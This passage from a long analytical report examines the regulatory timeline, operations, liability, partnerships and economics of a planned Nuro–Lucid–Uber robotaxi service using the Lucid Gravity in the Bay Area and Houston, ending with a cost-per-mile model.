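Because the DMV had not issued a deployment permit for the Gravity by November 5, Nuro could not have completed a CPUC application before November 6. That left at most 145 days until March 31, 64 fewer than Cruise needed. If approval took 198 days, as it did for Waymo, an application filed on November 6 would be approved on May 23, 2027.

Nuro would have little time even if the CPUC took only 42 days, as in the quickest case in the table. It would have to file by February 17 and already have its DMV permit by then. To allow for the DMV's review and notice periods, Nuro would have had to apply for that permit by the beginning of December.

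A paid driverless launch by March 31 therefore looks unlikely. Nuro would need to have already applied to the DMV or get an unusually quick decision from it, and the CPUC would then have to process a first application several months faster than it processed previous ones.

The companies could still open some kind of service by the March 31 deadline. With a Driverless Pilot permit, Nuro could give the public free driverless rides in Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, and it already has the DMV permit required for those rides. Paid rides with safety drivers would avoid the commission vote on a Tier 3 letter, but they would still require a DMV deployment permit for the Gravity. Free driverless rides look like the most realistic way to open on time, though they wouldn't be the paid launch the companies have promised.

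### What the Track 1A decision changes

The CPUC has been revising its robotaxi rules in rulemaking 25-08-013. Baker's proposed "Track 1A" decision of September 4, 2026, covers the first group of issues. It would keep the commission vote on a company's first Driverless Deployment permit, so it would do little to speed up the Gravity's paid launch.

| Subject | Earlier rule | Baker's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
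| Free driverless rides at airports | Not allowed | Allowed with the airport's written permission, a DMV permit covering the area, a safety plan for airport risks, and written approval from CPUC staff |
| Public information on the operational design domain | Only for Driverless Deployment | Also for Driverless Pilot and Drivered Deployment, with updates within one business day |
| Return to service after a DMV suspension | No clear process | Staff can restore the CPUC permit once the company shows that it has fixed the problem |
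| Routine exemptions from carrier rules | For deployment, only by commission order; for pilots, by staff for up to 24 months | Staff can grant certain exemptions, which last as long as the CPUC permit if the facts don't change |

The airport change could be useful to Nuro because its driverless testing permit covers the counties that contain San Francisco International Airport (San Mateo) and San Jose's airport (Santa Clara). With a Driverless Pilot permit and the airports' consent, Nuro could offer free driverless trips to either one, though only on surface streets.

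Baker would also set requirements for adding a vehicle model. In the pilots, the company would send CPUC staff proof of DMV permission and an updated plan for informing passengers and getting their consent. For driverless rides, it would also send an updated safety plan. In Driverless Deployment, the company would submit the same documents in a Tier 2 letter. These requirements would apply to Nuro if it later wanted to carry passengers in a vehicle other than the Gravity.

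#### Whether the commission adopted it

The commission could have voted as early as October 8 but was still working on the new rules at the end of the month, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*. An article on the Chinese site Sina Finance, *加州机场放开自动驾驶接送，第一次坐要注意啥？* (驾驶美学, 2026), reports that the commission unanimously adopted the airport changes on December 3. The article is labeled as AI-generated from public information, so it is weak evidence for the vote. Adoption seems likely but needs confirmation from the CPUC.

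The final text may also differ from the September proposal. Baker had proposed requiring written confirmation from staff before driverless airport rides began. *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* (洗车日, 2026), another AI-generated article on the same site, reports that a company with the right permit needs only the airport's consent and an email to the CPUC. If the report is correct, the commission made the rule easier for companies to meet.

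Baker's draft order would take effect on the day the commission adopts it. If the commission adopted it on December 3 with that provision intact, the new rules already apply. Rules for children riding alone will come in a later decision.

### The arguments over the new rules

Baker's summary of the comments mentions Waymo, Zoox, Tesla, Volkswagen and Lyft, but not Nuro or Uber. The rules these competitors debated will also apply to Nuro and Uber.

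#### How much to tell the public

Waymo, Zoox, Tesla and Volkswagen opposed new rules requiring companies to disclose where and when their robotaxis may operate, saying that the DMV already had this information. Tesla also called the information a trade secret. San Francisco's transport agencies and airport wanted the CPUC to publish it for pilot programs as well as paid services. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, the city's transport planning agency, asked for advance notice of changes.

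Baker proposed publishing the basic limits, such as the map, hours, road types and speeds, but not the technical details behind them. This seems like a sensible compromise. Tesla's objection is weak for driverless cars, because the DMV already posts most of these limits online. But San Francisco wouldn't get the advance notice it wanted, because a company would send its update to the CPUC after the DMV had approved the change.

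The county authority also wanted companies to repeat the 30-day attestation when an expansion materially affected their safety plan. Los Angeles's transportation department wanted it repeated for new types of road, such as freeways. Waymo replied that the attestation was meant to give new fleets some road experience, which an operating fleet already had, and Baker agreed.

Waymo's argument is convincing for a move from one suburb to the next but less so for freeways, where a car has to merge at high speed and can't easily stop in a safe place. The DMV's requirement of 25,000 miles before it changes a driverless testing permit partly addresses the concern about freeways, so a second waiting period at the CPUC might add little.

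#### Airports and suspended permits

Waymo, Zoox, Lyft and Tesla supported free driverless rides at airports and opposed separate reports on airport trips, saying existing reports already covered them. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance wanted a moratorium on commercial robotaxi service at airports until the CPUC resolved the main issues. Local branches of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) asked that the contracts between airports and robotaxi companies be made public, along with data on airport trips.

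Baker rejected the moratorium and didn't require the additional data, but he proposed publishing each airport's written permission. The unions' request for data seems easier to justify than a moratorium. An airport can already refuse robotaxis, but outsiders need to know how many trips the cars make to judge whether they cause congestion at the terminals.

The parties also disagreed about who should decide when a company may return after a suspension. Waymo wanted staff to handle most cases. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) and the city's airport wanted staff to restore only Drivered Pilot permits, and only if the suspension had nothing to do with safety or with misleading customers or the CPUC. The SEIU branches wanted local agencies' approval to be required too.

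Baker sided mostly with Waymo, though staff could refer difficult cases to the commissioners. Letting staff decide is faster, but it gives them a lot of discretion in the cases where the public has the most reason to want an open hearing. If the DMV suspended Nuro after a serious crash, Nuro could get its CPUC permit back without a vote, even if Palo Alto objected.

#### Local control

Uber and Lyft drivers protested at the CPUC in January 2026 (AP, *Lyft and Uber drivers protest Waymo robotaxis as California considers further regulations*, 2026). They protested there again on October 29, joined by public employees and local officials, and demanded that local governments have more say over robotaxis in their cities. Transport officials in San Diego made a similar demand in November (Murga, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, 2026).

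The CPUC has rejected such demands before. San Francisco's two transport agencies asked it to reconsider its 2020 decision on paid service. CPUC's *Order Modifying Certain Holdings of Decision 20-11-046 and Denying Rehearing* (2021) changed parts of that decision but denied a rehearing. When San Diego's transit agency raised local control in its protest against Waymo's expansion, Waymo replied that the commission had already decided against a patchwork of local rules. Staff said the issue belonged in the rulemaking, but Baker's proposal for the rulemaking doesn't address it.

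The worry that city vetoes would create a patchwork is reasonable. A Gravity driving from San Jose to Daly City on surface streets passes through many cities, and a refusal by one of them could cut the route in two. The case against a smaller local role is weaker, because cities could choose where robotaxis may stop on busy streets, or learn how many cars a company plans to run, without blocking the service.

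Disability groups have mostly argued for expansion. Organizations for blind people, including the National Federation of the Blind of California, supported Waymo's 2026 request, and supporters generally cited better access to transport and fewer crashes. If a city could refuse robotaxis, it could take away a way for people who can't drive to get around. That is a good argument against local bans, but it doesn't resolve San Diego's complaint that stopped robotaxis could block the buses, trolleys and paratransit vehicles that many disabled people also use.

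## How Uber would run the service

If the companies have all their permits by the spring of 2027, a rider in downtown Mountain View could request a trip to downtown Palo Alto, about seven miles away, in the Uber app, as she would for a ride with a human driver. A Gravity could take her within the limits of Nuro's present DMV permit, because the whole trip can follow surface streets in Santa Clara County. Under the same limits, Uber would have to send a human driver for a trip to San Francisco.

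### From request to drop-off

Selected Uber employees have ordered Gravitys through the app since April, but Uber hasn't announced how it will offer the car to the public. The best guide is its service with Waymo in Austin and Atlanta. A rider there requests an ordinary Uber and may get a Waymo at the same price, with no tip. Riders can improve their odds of getting a Waymo with a setting in the app, or switch to a human driver if they don't want a robotaxi.

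Riders in those cities can refuse a Waymo but can't insist on one. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the experience a "crapshoot" for this reason, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026). A separate button for the Gravity would let riders insist on one, but they could face long waits while the fleet is small. With 20 cars spread over two counties, the nearest free one might be 25 minutes away, while a human driver could arrive in five. Uber will probably mix robotaxis and human drivers at first, if only to hide the shortage of Gravitys.

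The companies haven't published fares. O'Melveny (2025), the law firm that advised Lucid, calls the program "premium", while Uber's Sarfraz Maredia promised "affordable" rides in a statement that Chowdhry quoted. If Uber copies its Austin arrangement, riders will pay the same fare as for a human-driven car in the same category at that moment, including any surge pricing.

#### Finding the car and getting in

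The Gravity has to choose a place where it can stop legally and safely, and the app may then ask the passenger to walk there. A human driver can see a passenger waving across the street and pull over, or phone to ask which door they are standing at. The car the companies showed in January has lights in its roof unit that can display the passenger's initials, which should help people find their car outside a busy train station. In Austin, riders unlock Waymo cars with the Uber app, and the Gravity will presumably work the same way.

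The rider also has to shut the door properly, because a robotaxi can't leave with a door open. Waymo has paid delivery couriers in Atlanta to close doors that passengers left open.

#### During the ride

The cabin screen shows the car's planned path and, when the car stops, the reason. GeekRadar points out that a passenger looking out of a side window may not see a pedestrian in front of the car, so she couldn't tell from a stationary dot on a map why the car had stopped.

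The screen shows only the software's interpretation of a situation. If the Gravity stops because the software has misclassified a plastic bag as a solid object, the screen may report an obstacle when the passenger can see that it's only a bag. If the software can't interpret the situation, the screen may show little more than that the car is waiting for help.

She then has two other controls, one to contact support and one to ask the car to pull over. The second sends a request to the driving software rather than braking immediately. If the car is traveling at 35 mph and needs 20 seconds to find a safe gap at the curb, it will travel up to about 1,000 feet before it stops. That is usually better than stopping in a traffic lane, but it may feel like a long way to someone who is ill or frightened. Uber could reduce the worry by immediately confirming the request on the screen and showing the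 planned stopping place.

A rider who contacts support reaches a person, but that person may not know why the car has stopped. If different teams handle rider support and remote assistance, possibly at different companies, the support agent needs to see what the remote assistant sees in order to explain the stop or help the rider.

#### Lost property

A rider who leaves a phone in an ordinary Uber can contact the driver, who may still be nearby. A robotaxi has no driver to check the back seat, and the next passenger could get in two minutes later. Staff could retrieve the phone when the car returns to its depot, or Uber could take the car out of service early. Uber hasn't explained its plan for the Lucid Gravity. A cabin camera that detected items left behind after each ride would help a lot, though passengers might reasonably want to know what else it records.

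### Who does the work behind the ride

Besides driving, a taxi driver cleans and refuels the car, notices strange noises from the wheels and talks to the police. Someone else has to do these jobs for the Gravity, and some of the evidence about who will do them is stronger than the rest.

| Job | During the tests | In the paid service | Basis for the paid service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owning the cars | Nuro | Uber or its fleet partners | Partnership announcement of July 2025 |
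| Maintaining the driving software | Nuro | Nuro | Same announcement |
| Charging, cleaning and repairs | Not public | Uber, at a depot it has secured in Houston; not public for the Bay Area | Houston announcement of June 2026 |
| Remote assistance | Nuro | Uber | Nuro's expectation, as AiSeek reported it |
| Rider support | Employees can ask the safety driver, if there is one | Probably Uber, through its app | Uber's design for the cabin |
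| Answering police and firefighters | Nuro | Whoever holds the DMV permit, or staff it designates | California regulations |

Only the last row is based on a legal requirement. The others come from company announcements, except for remote assistance, which comes from a second-hand account of what Nuro expects. The companies may have settled all of this in their contracts, but they haven't published terms that would let an outsider check.

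A fleet partner would be an outside company that buys the cars or manages them for Uber, as rental and logistics firms do with other vehicles. Uber could then expand without owning every Gravity itself, but it would have less direct control over whether the cars are clean.

#### The Houston depot

Uber has secured a 50,000-square-foot depot and a smaller "pitstop" in Houston, according to Nuro (2026). InsideEVs reported in *After San Francisco, The Lucid Gravity Robotaxi Eyes Its Next Big Market* that staff will charge, clean and maintain the cars at the depot, which will have four megawatts of power and 40 fast chargers.

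These figures allow a rough estimate of how many cars the depot could support. If all 40 chargers run at once, each gets an average of 100 kilowatts. The Gravity can charge at up to 400 kilowatts and add 200 miles in as little as 11 minutes, according to Kothari. The building's power supply, rather than the car, will therefore often limit charging speed. If a robotaxi drives 200 miles a day and uses 0.35 kilowatt-hours per mile, somewhat more than the ordinary Gravity because of its sensors and computer, it needs 70 kilowatt-hours a day, or 42 minutes on a charger at 100 kilowatts.

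The depot could supply 96,000 kilowatt-hours a day at full power, enough for almost 1,400 cars. In practice it would serve far fewer, because cars tend to come in during the same quiet hours. Space is a tighter limit, since at 300 square feet per car, including room to maneuver, the building would hold about 165 cars if it contained nothing else. So the depot looks suited to a fleet of a few hundred, most of which would be on the road or parked elsewhere at any given time.

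Cleaning may be harder to schedule than charging, which Uber can plan an hour ahead, because no one can predict when a passenger will spill a drink. If the nearest depot is half an hour away, a spill costs at least an hour of fares, which is presumably why Uber wants smaller pitstops as well as depots. Uber is also spending more than $100 million on charging stations for self-driving cars, according to *‘They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues’* (Yildirim, 2026).

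#### When the police call

Nuro holds the DMV permit, so its staff should be the ones meeting California's 30-second limit for emergency calls during the tests. If Uber's staff take over these calls later, Nuro will remain responsible to the DMV.

It would be safer to give the police one number and one team that can both talk to them and immobilize the car. The Gravity carries three companies' logos, and an officer at a burning house shouldn't have to work out which company to call.

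### Who pays after a crash

If a driverless Gravity fails to stop for a pedestrian in a crosswalk and injures both the pedestrian and a paying passenger, they can bring claims only against companies or another road user who helped cause the crash. When a car has a safety driver, that driver is an obvious person to blame. After the fatal Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver and found no basis for criminal charges against Uber.

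Which company is at fault would depend on the cause. If the software never detected the pedestrian, her lawyers would look first at Nuro. If Nuro's software sent a command to brake hard and the car didn't do so, they would look at Lucid. If a technician had left mud on a lidar unit, Uber or its depot contractor might be at fault. She couldn't know the cause on the day, so she would probably sue all three companies and rely on the recorded data to establish it. California's product liability law helps her, since a person injured by a defective product generally doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

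California holds carriers that charge for rides to a duty of "utmost care" toward passengers, a stricter standard than ordinary negligence. But Uber's terms of use, which the pedestrian never agreed to, generally send riders' claims to private arbitration instead of a jury.

The DMV's rules require Nuro to be able to pay $5 million, but that amount covers the whole fleet, so one crash with several severe injuries could use it up. Uber must provide $1 million in liability coverage for each trip with a human driver, but that rule doesn't extend to robotaxis. The three companies haven't announced what additional insurance they will carry or how they would divide a claim among themselves. How they divide it would matter little to an injured person if all three are solvent. It matters more for safety, because the company that pays for a type of crash has the most reason to prevent it.

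### Many companies' robotaxis in one app

The Gravity is one of many robotaxis that Uber wants to offer. Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) states that the company aims to become "the world's leading commercialization platform for autonomous vehicles". In practice, other companies develop the driving software, while Uber brings the passengers and helps with local operations.

Uber (2025) reported 20 "autonomous partners" in its second-quarter results, while AiSeek put the number of robotaxi makers partnered with Uber at more than a dozen in November 2026. The larger figure probably includes companies that make delivery robots and self-driving trucks. Neither figure shows how many partners have a working service.

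By August 2026, robotaxis were running on Uber in seven cities, and chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi expected as many as 15 by the end of the year, Yildirim reported. The previous November, Uber had expected at least ten, according to The Fly's *Uber sees AV deployments in at least 10 cities*. It had also named the San Francisco Bay Area among the markets for 2026 and 2027, but the Bay Area won't open by the end of 2026.

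The fleets are small. Trader-Zeitung's *Kommerzielle Skalierung* (2026) reported about 700 fully driverless vehicles on Uber's platform in November, and ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026) reported that Uber aims for more than 2,000 by the end of 2027. Because that increase of roughly 1,300 cars covers all partners, Uber seems to expect hundreds of Gravitys by then rather than thousands, even though it has committed to buying tens of thousands over six years.

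#### The case for a shared app

Uber already has passengers, while a new robotaxi company with its own app has to persuade people to install it and will lose them if their first few requests find no car. On Uber, 20 Gravitys can be useful on the first day because human drivers cover every trip the robotaxis can't. Demand in the region also seems healthy. Uber (2026) reports that Los Angeles and San Francisco were among the US markets where its prices fell most, and that trips in those markets grew faster than in the rest of the country. Uber has grown in both cities despite strong competition from Waymo.

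The other advantage is that human drivers can cover peak demand. Suppose an area needs 100 cars for 20 hours of the day and 400 for the other four, a total of 3,600 car-hours. A company with only robotaxis would need 400 of them to serve everyone, and they would be busy for 38% of their 9,600 available hours. If Uber had 100 robotaxis and used human drivers for the rest, it could keep the robotaxis busy almost constantly, and they would provide about two thirds of the car-hours.

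This example leaves out charging and assumes that human drivers will turn up for four busy hours a day, which depends on how much they earn in those hours. The argument also gets weaker as robotaxis get cheaper, because leaving a purpose-built car idle would matter much less if it cost a third as much as a Gravity.

Mixing robotaxis with human drivers gives Uber an interest in keeping those drivers on the road, which its lobbying reflects. In New Jersey, Uber proposed that human drivers provide at least 85% of rides on robotaxi platforms during a three-year pilot, while Waymo favored high permit fees for new robotaxi operators, according to *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026), a Chinese report by IT之家 based on the *Financial Times*. Uber's proposal would have kept out robotaxi-only apps like Waymo's, and Waymo's would have hurt Uber because the fees would have fallen hardest on newcomers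 like its partner Nuro.

#### What happened with Waymo

The main objection is that a successful supplier can leave and take its cars along, as Waymo has already started to do. *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix* (Popa, 2026) reported in June that Waymo's robotaxis had left Uber's app in Phoenix after a three-year pilot. *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (Popa, 2026) reported that Waymo notified Uber in July that it would launch its own app in those two cities in January 2028, and that Uber's shares fell more than four percent.

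The break between Waymo and Uber is less complete than some headlines suggest. Waymo's notice ends the exclusive arrangement in January 2028, but the contract runs until May 2028 (Huang, 2026, *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi role as app control battle intensifies*). Uber plans to keep listing Waymo's cars while the agreement lasts, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026), so riders should be able to book a Waymo in either app for about four months. Uber also benefits because it can bring other companies' robotaxis to Austin and Atlanta.

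Uber's disputes with Waymo point to problems the Gravity service could also have. People familiar with the matter said Waymo complained about Uber's routing and the cleanliness of the cars, while Uber complained about limits on how it could deploy them. IT之家 reported that a group of Waymo cars got lost in Atlanta in May 2026, allegedly because of Uber's routing, and that Uber wrote to Waymo about the cars illegally passing school buses. These accounts come from unnamed people on both sides, so it is unclear who was at fault. But the disputes arose where one company's duties met the other's, and the Gravity service will divide duties among three companies.

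Waymo chose the earliest date its contract allowed, which is fairly strong evidence that a developer with a good car and a well-known name would rather have its own customers. It also suggests that the developers with the best technology have the least need for Uber's app, so Uber could end up with the weaker ones.

Nuro has less reason to leave Uber than Waymo did. Its business is licensing software, it has no ride-hailing app for the public, and O'Melveny describes the Gravity program as exclusive to Uber's platform. But the exclusivity applies only to that program. Lucid will also sell robotaxis to Bolt, and Nuro can look for other customers.

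Ownership also changes the risk. When Waymo leaves, it takes its cars with it. If Uber and Nuro fell out, Uber or its fleet partners would keep the Gravitys, but the cars couldn't carry anyone without Nuro's software and permits. Uber would have to install another company's system and go through the approvals again. Uber is therefore less likely to lose its fleet suddenly, but it risks owning thousands of cars that can't drive themselves. That risk is considerable because Uber expects to commit more than $10 billion to robotaxis over the coming years. Yildirim reported that Khosrowshahi also wants the rollout to be "slower" and "more deliberate" than AI's, to avoid a public backlash.

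### More Bay Area cities, then Houston

The companies plan to add Bay Area cities in 2027 but haven't named them. Cities in Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, such as San Jose and Redwood City, are the easiest to add because Nuro's driverless testing permit already covers them. Adding San Francisco or Oakland would require a change to the permit. A cautious company would also add cities next to the ones it serves, so that it can look after the cars from the same depot.

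The service should expand to Houston in mid-2027. Uber plans to start using the depot early that year, according to TTNews' *Uber Offers Robotaxis in Houston to Take On Waymo*. Uber warns in the announcement that "testing and validation" and "regulatory developments" could change the timing, but nearly every company includes such warnings in its releases, so they reveal little about Houston.

Texas has simpler rules than California. Under Senate Bill 2807, which the state passed in 2025, a company needs authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before it can run cars commercially without a human driver. The company has to certify, among other things, that its cars

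- can obey Texas traffic laws
- have a device that records data
- can reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails
- carry the required insurance

It must also give the state a plan for police and firefighters. The department can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorization if the cars endanger the public. Texas doesn't require a minimum number of test miles or a second permit like the CPUC's, and cities can't add their own rules for self-driving cars.

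Nuro doesn't mention the authorization in its June summary of the Houston plan. Its current tests there don't need it because they have safety drivers on board. Nuro's April guide for Texas first responders looks like the kind of plan the state requires, which suggests that the company was at least preparing to apply.

Houston might get the full service before the Bay Area if California's regulators take as long to decide on Nuro's first permit for paid driverless rides as they did on earlier permits. The first full launch would then depend heavily on Nuro's own judgment that the car is ready, because Texas has a simpler process that relies mostly on the company's certification.

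A taxi that avoids freeways will also be harder to run in Houston, a large, spread-out city where people use freeways for many ordinary trips. Until Nuro lets its driverless cars use freeways in Texas, the service will mainly suit short rides within a few neighborhoods, and Uber's human drivers will have to take the other trips.

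## Vehicle orders, production and the cost per mile

Uber could start service in a few suburbs with dozens of Gravity SUVs, but it has agreed to buy tens of thousands of Lucid robotaxis. Lucid has to stay in business to deliver them, and it used about $3 of cash for every $1 of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Uber also needs a driverless ride to cost less than one with a human driver.

### What Uber has ordered

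In July 2025, Uber agreed to invest $300 million in Lucid and planned to deploy at least 20,000 Lucid vehicles over six years (Lucid, 2025). On April 14, 2026, Uber added $200 million to its investment and raised the order to at least 35,000 vehicles. Most of these will be a model other than the Gravity, although Electrek described all 35,000 as Gravitys.

Under the terms in Lucid's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Uber and its chosen fleet operators agreed to buy at least 25,000 robotaxis based on the Midsize, a smaller, cheaper Lucid that isn't in production yet. The original order was for 20,000 vehicles, but the first contract allows one order to offset part of the other, so the combined minimum is 35,000. That leaves 10,000 Gravitys. In 2025 Lucid's interim chief executive had told investors to expect at least 20,000 Gravitys, according to MarketBeat's *Lucid Group Q2 2025 Earnings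 Call Transcript* (2025). Uber's total order therefore grew by 75%, while its commitment to the Gravity seems to have halved.

The two orders also cover different six-year periods. The Midsize period begins when production starts, which Lucid hopes will be in late 2028. The table assumes that the Gravity period begins around the end of 2026.

| | Gravity | Midsize |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum order | 10,000 | 25,000 |
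| Six-year period | End of 2026 to end of 2032 | Late 2028 to late 2034 |
| Average per year | 1,667 | 4,167 |

Lucid would need to build about 5,800 cars a year (35,000 divided by six) only while it was building both models. The average over the full eight years is less than 4,400. Production will probably start below that rate, given Uber's target of just over 2,000 driverless vehicles from all its partners by the end of 2027.

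#### How firm the order is

The minimum purchase commitment has conditions, though it is still much stronger than a statement of intent. For the 25,000 Midsize robotaxis, Lucid must keep producing the ordinary Midsize, meet certain volume and quality thresholds, and fill orders on time. It also needs the relevant permits for sales outside the United States.

Lucid redacted parts of the contract. Lucid's public summary omits the price per car, any penalty for Uber if it buys too few, and what happens if Lucid delivers good cars but Nuro's software isn't ready to drive them.

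#### What Uber's investments are worth

Electrek (2026) reported that Uber held 37,753,583 Lucid shares in April, or 11.5% of the company. Uber bought 24,038,462 of them with its second investment, at $8.32 each. If it bought the rest with the first $300 million, it paid about $21.87 per share for them. On November 4 the shares traded at $3.46, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid Group Q3 2026* (2026). At that price, Uber's $500 million investment was worth about $131 million.

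Lucid has issued more shares since April. Unless Uber bought some of them, its stake had fallen to about 9.6% by the end of June. Without Lucid's consent, Uber generally can't sell the shares from its second purchase until about October 2027.

Uber made a loss on the investment, but it was also paying for a product. Lucid planned to spend the second $200 million designing and developing the Midsize robotaxi, which comes to $8,000 for each of the 25,000 cars. Uber can count part of the money as a development cost if Lucid delivers the cars, but otherwise it will have paid for development without getting them.

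Uber has also invested in Nuro. Goytia (2025), in *Uber to Roll Out 20,000 Robotaxis in Lucid, Nuro Deal*, described the amount as undisclosed but in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A figure of nearly $500 million has since circulated but remains unconfirmed.

### Building the robotaxis in Arizona

Lucid builds the Gravity at its factory in Casa Grande, Arizona. The robotaxi version, named the "Gravity Plus" in the contracts, is supposed to get its self-driving sensors on the production line.

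Lucid (2026) reported in May that it had delivered all the "alpha" robotaxis, the first batch of test cars. By August it had begun delivering "production-validation" Gravitys to Nuro, according to Lucid's *Form 8-K* (2026). Carmakers build these cars to check that the factory's tools and processes can produce the final design consistently.

The next step is to build cars for the paid service. In late November AiSeek reported that Lucid expected to start production within weeks, but Lucid doesn't appear to have announced a start by early December. A short delay needn't hold up the launch, because Lucid built an average of 227 vehicles a week in the third quarter and a hundred Gravitys would be less than half a week's output. The first robotaxis will, however, need more inspection than ordinary cars.

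#### A factory with room to spare

Lambert (2026), in *Lucid (LCID) Q3 deliveries drop 7% as it slashes production by 38%*, gives Lucid's output for the year:

| Quarter of 2026 | Built | Delivered | Added to or taken from stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 5,500 | 3,093 | +2,407 |
| Second | 4,774 | 3,953 | +821 |
| Third | 2,954 | 3,806 | −852 |
| Total | 13,228 | 10,852 | +2,376 |

Lucid cut production because it had too many unsold cars. In June it laid off 18% of its staff and, according to Dnistran (2026) in *Lucid Production Plunges As The EV Maker Tries To Clear Inventory*, ended one of its two shifts in Arizona. It also withdrew its target of building 25,000 to 27,000 vehicles in 2026. Third-quarter production was officially 24% lower than a year earlier. Lambert puts the real fall at about 40%, because the 2025 figure left out more than 1,000 vehicles that Lucid had sent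 to Saudi Arabia for final assembly.

At its third-quarter pace, Lucid would build about 11,800 vehicles a year. The Gravity order would take up 14% of that, and the two Uber orders together would take up about half in the years when they overlap. Lucid built 5,500 vehicles in the first quarter, so the factory should be able to handle the Gravity order. The order would use idle capacity, which is a large part of its appeal for Lucid.

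Parts supply could still limit production. A supplier's problem with second-row seats held up Gravity deliveries for 29 days in the first quarter. A similar delay to the Midsize robotaxis could postpone revenue and put Uber's order at risk, because its commitment to buy them depends on timely delivery.

### Whether Lucid can last until the orders are due

Lucid had revenue of $405 million in the second quarter, and its cost of revenue, mostly the cost of making its vehicles, was $832 million. It wrote down inventory and purchase commitments by $299 million that quarter, so the cost of revenue probably overstates what the next car would cost to build. After research, sales and administration costs, Lucid's operating loss was $1.08 billion. Lucid used $2.9 billion of cash for operations and capital spending in the first half of the year.

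Lucid (2026) reported using 30% less cash in the third quarter than in the previous quarter, which implies that it used about $1.03 billion. Its revenue was $350 million. Dobler (2026), in *Lucid erhält 1,75 Mrd. Dollar mehr Kredit vom Saudi-Fonds PIF*, also put cash use at almost three times revenue.

Some of the savings will be hard to repeat. In August Lucid identified $1.4 billion in possible cash savings for 2026:

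- $600 million to $800 million from inventory
- about $500 million from capital spending
- about $200 million from operating expenses

Selling surplus cars brings in cash once. After that, Lucid has to sell new cars for more than they cost.

Lucid depends on Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), whose affiliate is its majority shareholder. In November PIF increased a loan facility by $1.75 billion, which raised Lucid's liquidity (cash plus available credit) to $3.75 billion. Lucid expects this to last into the fourth quarter of 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St. If Lucid kept using cash at its third-quarter rate, it would run out in late August 2027. It would have to use at least 9% less cash per quarter on average to last until October.

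Even by its own forecast, Lucid will run out of money about a year before it plans to build the first Midsize robotaxi for Uber. It will almost certainly need more funding before then, so the larger part of Uber's order depends heavily on PIF's willingness to keep funding the company.

Uber's order alone wouldn't fix this. At $50,000 for each Midsize and the Gravity's starting price of $81,750, 35,000 cars would bring in about $2.1 billion over roughly eight years, excluding the self-driving hardware. Lucid used more cash than that in the first six months of 2026.

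### The second fleet, for Bolt in Europe

Lucid made a similar agreement with Bolt in September 2026. Browning (2026) reported in *Lucid and Bolt target 25,000 autonomous vehicles across Europe* that the 25,000 or more self-driving vehicles in the agreement will be based on the Midsize. The companies will develop the vehicle together, and Bolt will set the requirements for the vehicle. Bolt intends to own and run the fleet and wants 100,000 self-driving vehicles on its platform by 2035.

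Nobody had named a supplier for the driving software before Bolt chose NVIDIA in October. The cars will collect data in Madrid in 2027, at first without riders, and even this stage needs regulatory approval, according to Lambert. Bolt hasn't specified which Lucid model will go to Madrid. It names Germany and France as its next key markets.

The Bolt plan looks less certain than the Uber order because Uber has a purchase contract with a stated minimum and Bolt has agreed to "deploy" the vehicles. Bolt's software partner still has to collect European driving data, while Nuro already has cars on the road without safety drivers.

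Together, the two plans call for 50,000 Midsize robotaxis, more than four times as many vehicles as Lucid would build in a year at its third-quarter pace. Higher volume could lower the cost of each car for both customers. But if production falls behind, Lucid will have to choose which customer waits. Both plans also depend on the same new model, and Lucid has already delayed its consumer launch to the second half of 2027.

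### What a mile might cost

Kothari points out that the Gravity needs heavy use to recover its price. Lucid hasn't published the price of the robotaxi, but the consumer version starts at $81,750. At that price, a bare vehicle that lasts 300,000 miles costs 27 cents a mile.

To estimate the full cost, suppose a Gravity is on the road 10 hours a day and averages 20 mph, including stops, so it drives 200 miles a day. The vehicle price is public, but every other figure in the table is an assumption for illustration.

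| Cost | Assumption | Cents per mile driven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle | $81,750 over 300,000 miles | 27 |
| Sensors and computer | $40,000 over 300,000 miles | 13 |
| Electricity | 0.35 kilowatt-hours per mile at 25 cents each | 9 |
| Maintenance and tires | 8 cents per mile | 8 |
| Nuro's fee | 15 cents per mile | 15 |
| Remote assistance | One worker at $40 an hour for every 20 cars | 10 |
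| Cleaning and depot | $40 a day | 20 |
| Insurance | $40 a day | 20 |
| Total | | 122 |

The car also has to drive to each pickup without earning anything. If 40% of its miles are empty, it drives 1.67 miles for every mile with a passenger, and the cost rises to $2.04 per passenger mile. The seven-mile trip from Mountain View to Palo Alto would cost about $14 to provide. These estimates leave out interest, rider support, Uber's overhead, and the car's resale value.

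The general formula is

*cost per passenger mile = (V/L + m + h/s + F/(sH)) / (1 − e)*

where *V* is the price of the equipped car and *L* its lifetime in miles. Costs that rise with distance are *m* per mile, remote assistance is *h* per hour, and cleaning, depot and insurance are *F* per day. The car averages *s* miles per hour for *H* hours a day, and *e* is the share of its miles that are empty.

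#### More hours on the road

Running a car for more hours a day lowers its cost per mile, mainly by spreading the daily costs over more miles. A little-used car may also become obsolete before it wears out, so the next table assumes that Uber retires each car after 300,000 miles or six years, whichever comes first.

| Hours a day | Miles a day | Cost per mile driven | Cost per passenger mile | Cost per hour on the road |
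| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100 | $1.77 | $2.96 | $35 |
| 10 | 200 | $1.22 | $2.04 | $24 |
| 15 | 300 | $1.09 | $1.82 | $22 |
| 20 | 400 | $1.02 | $1.71 | $20 |

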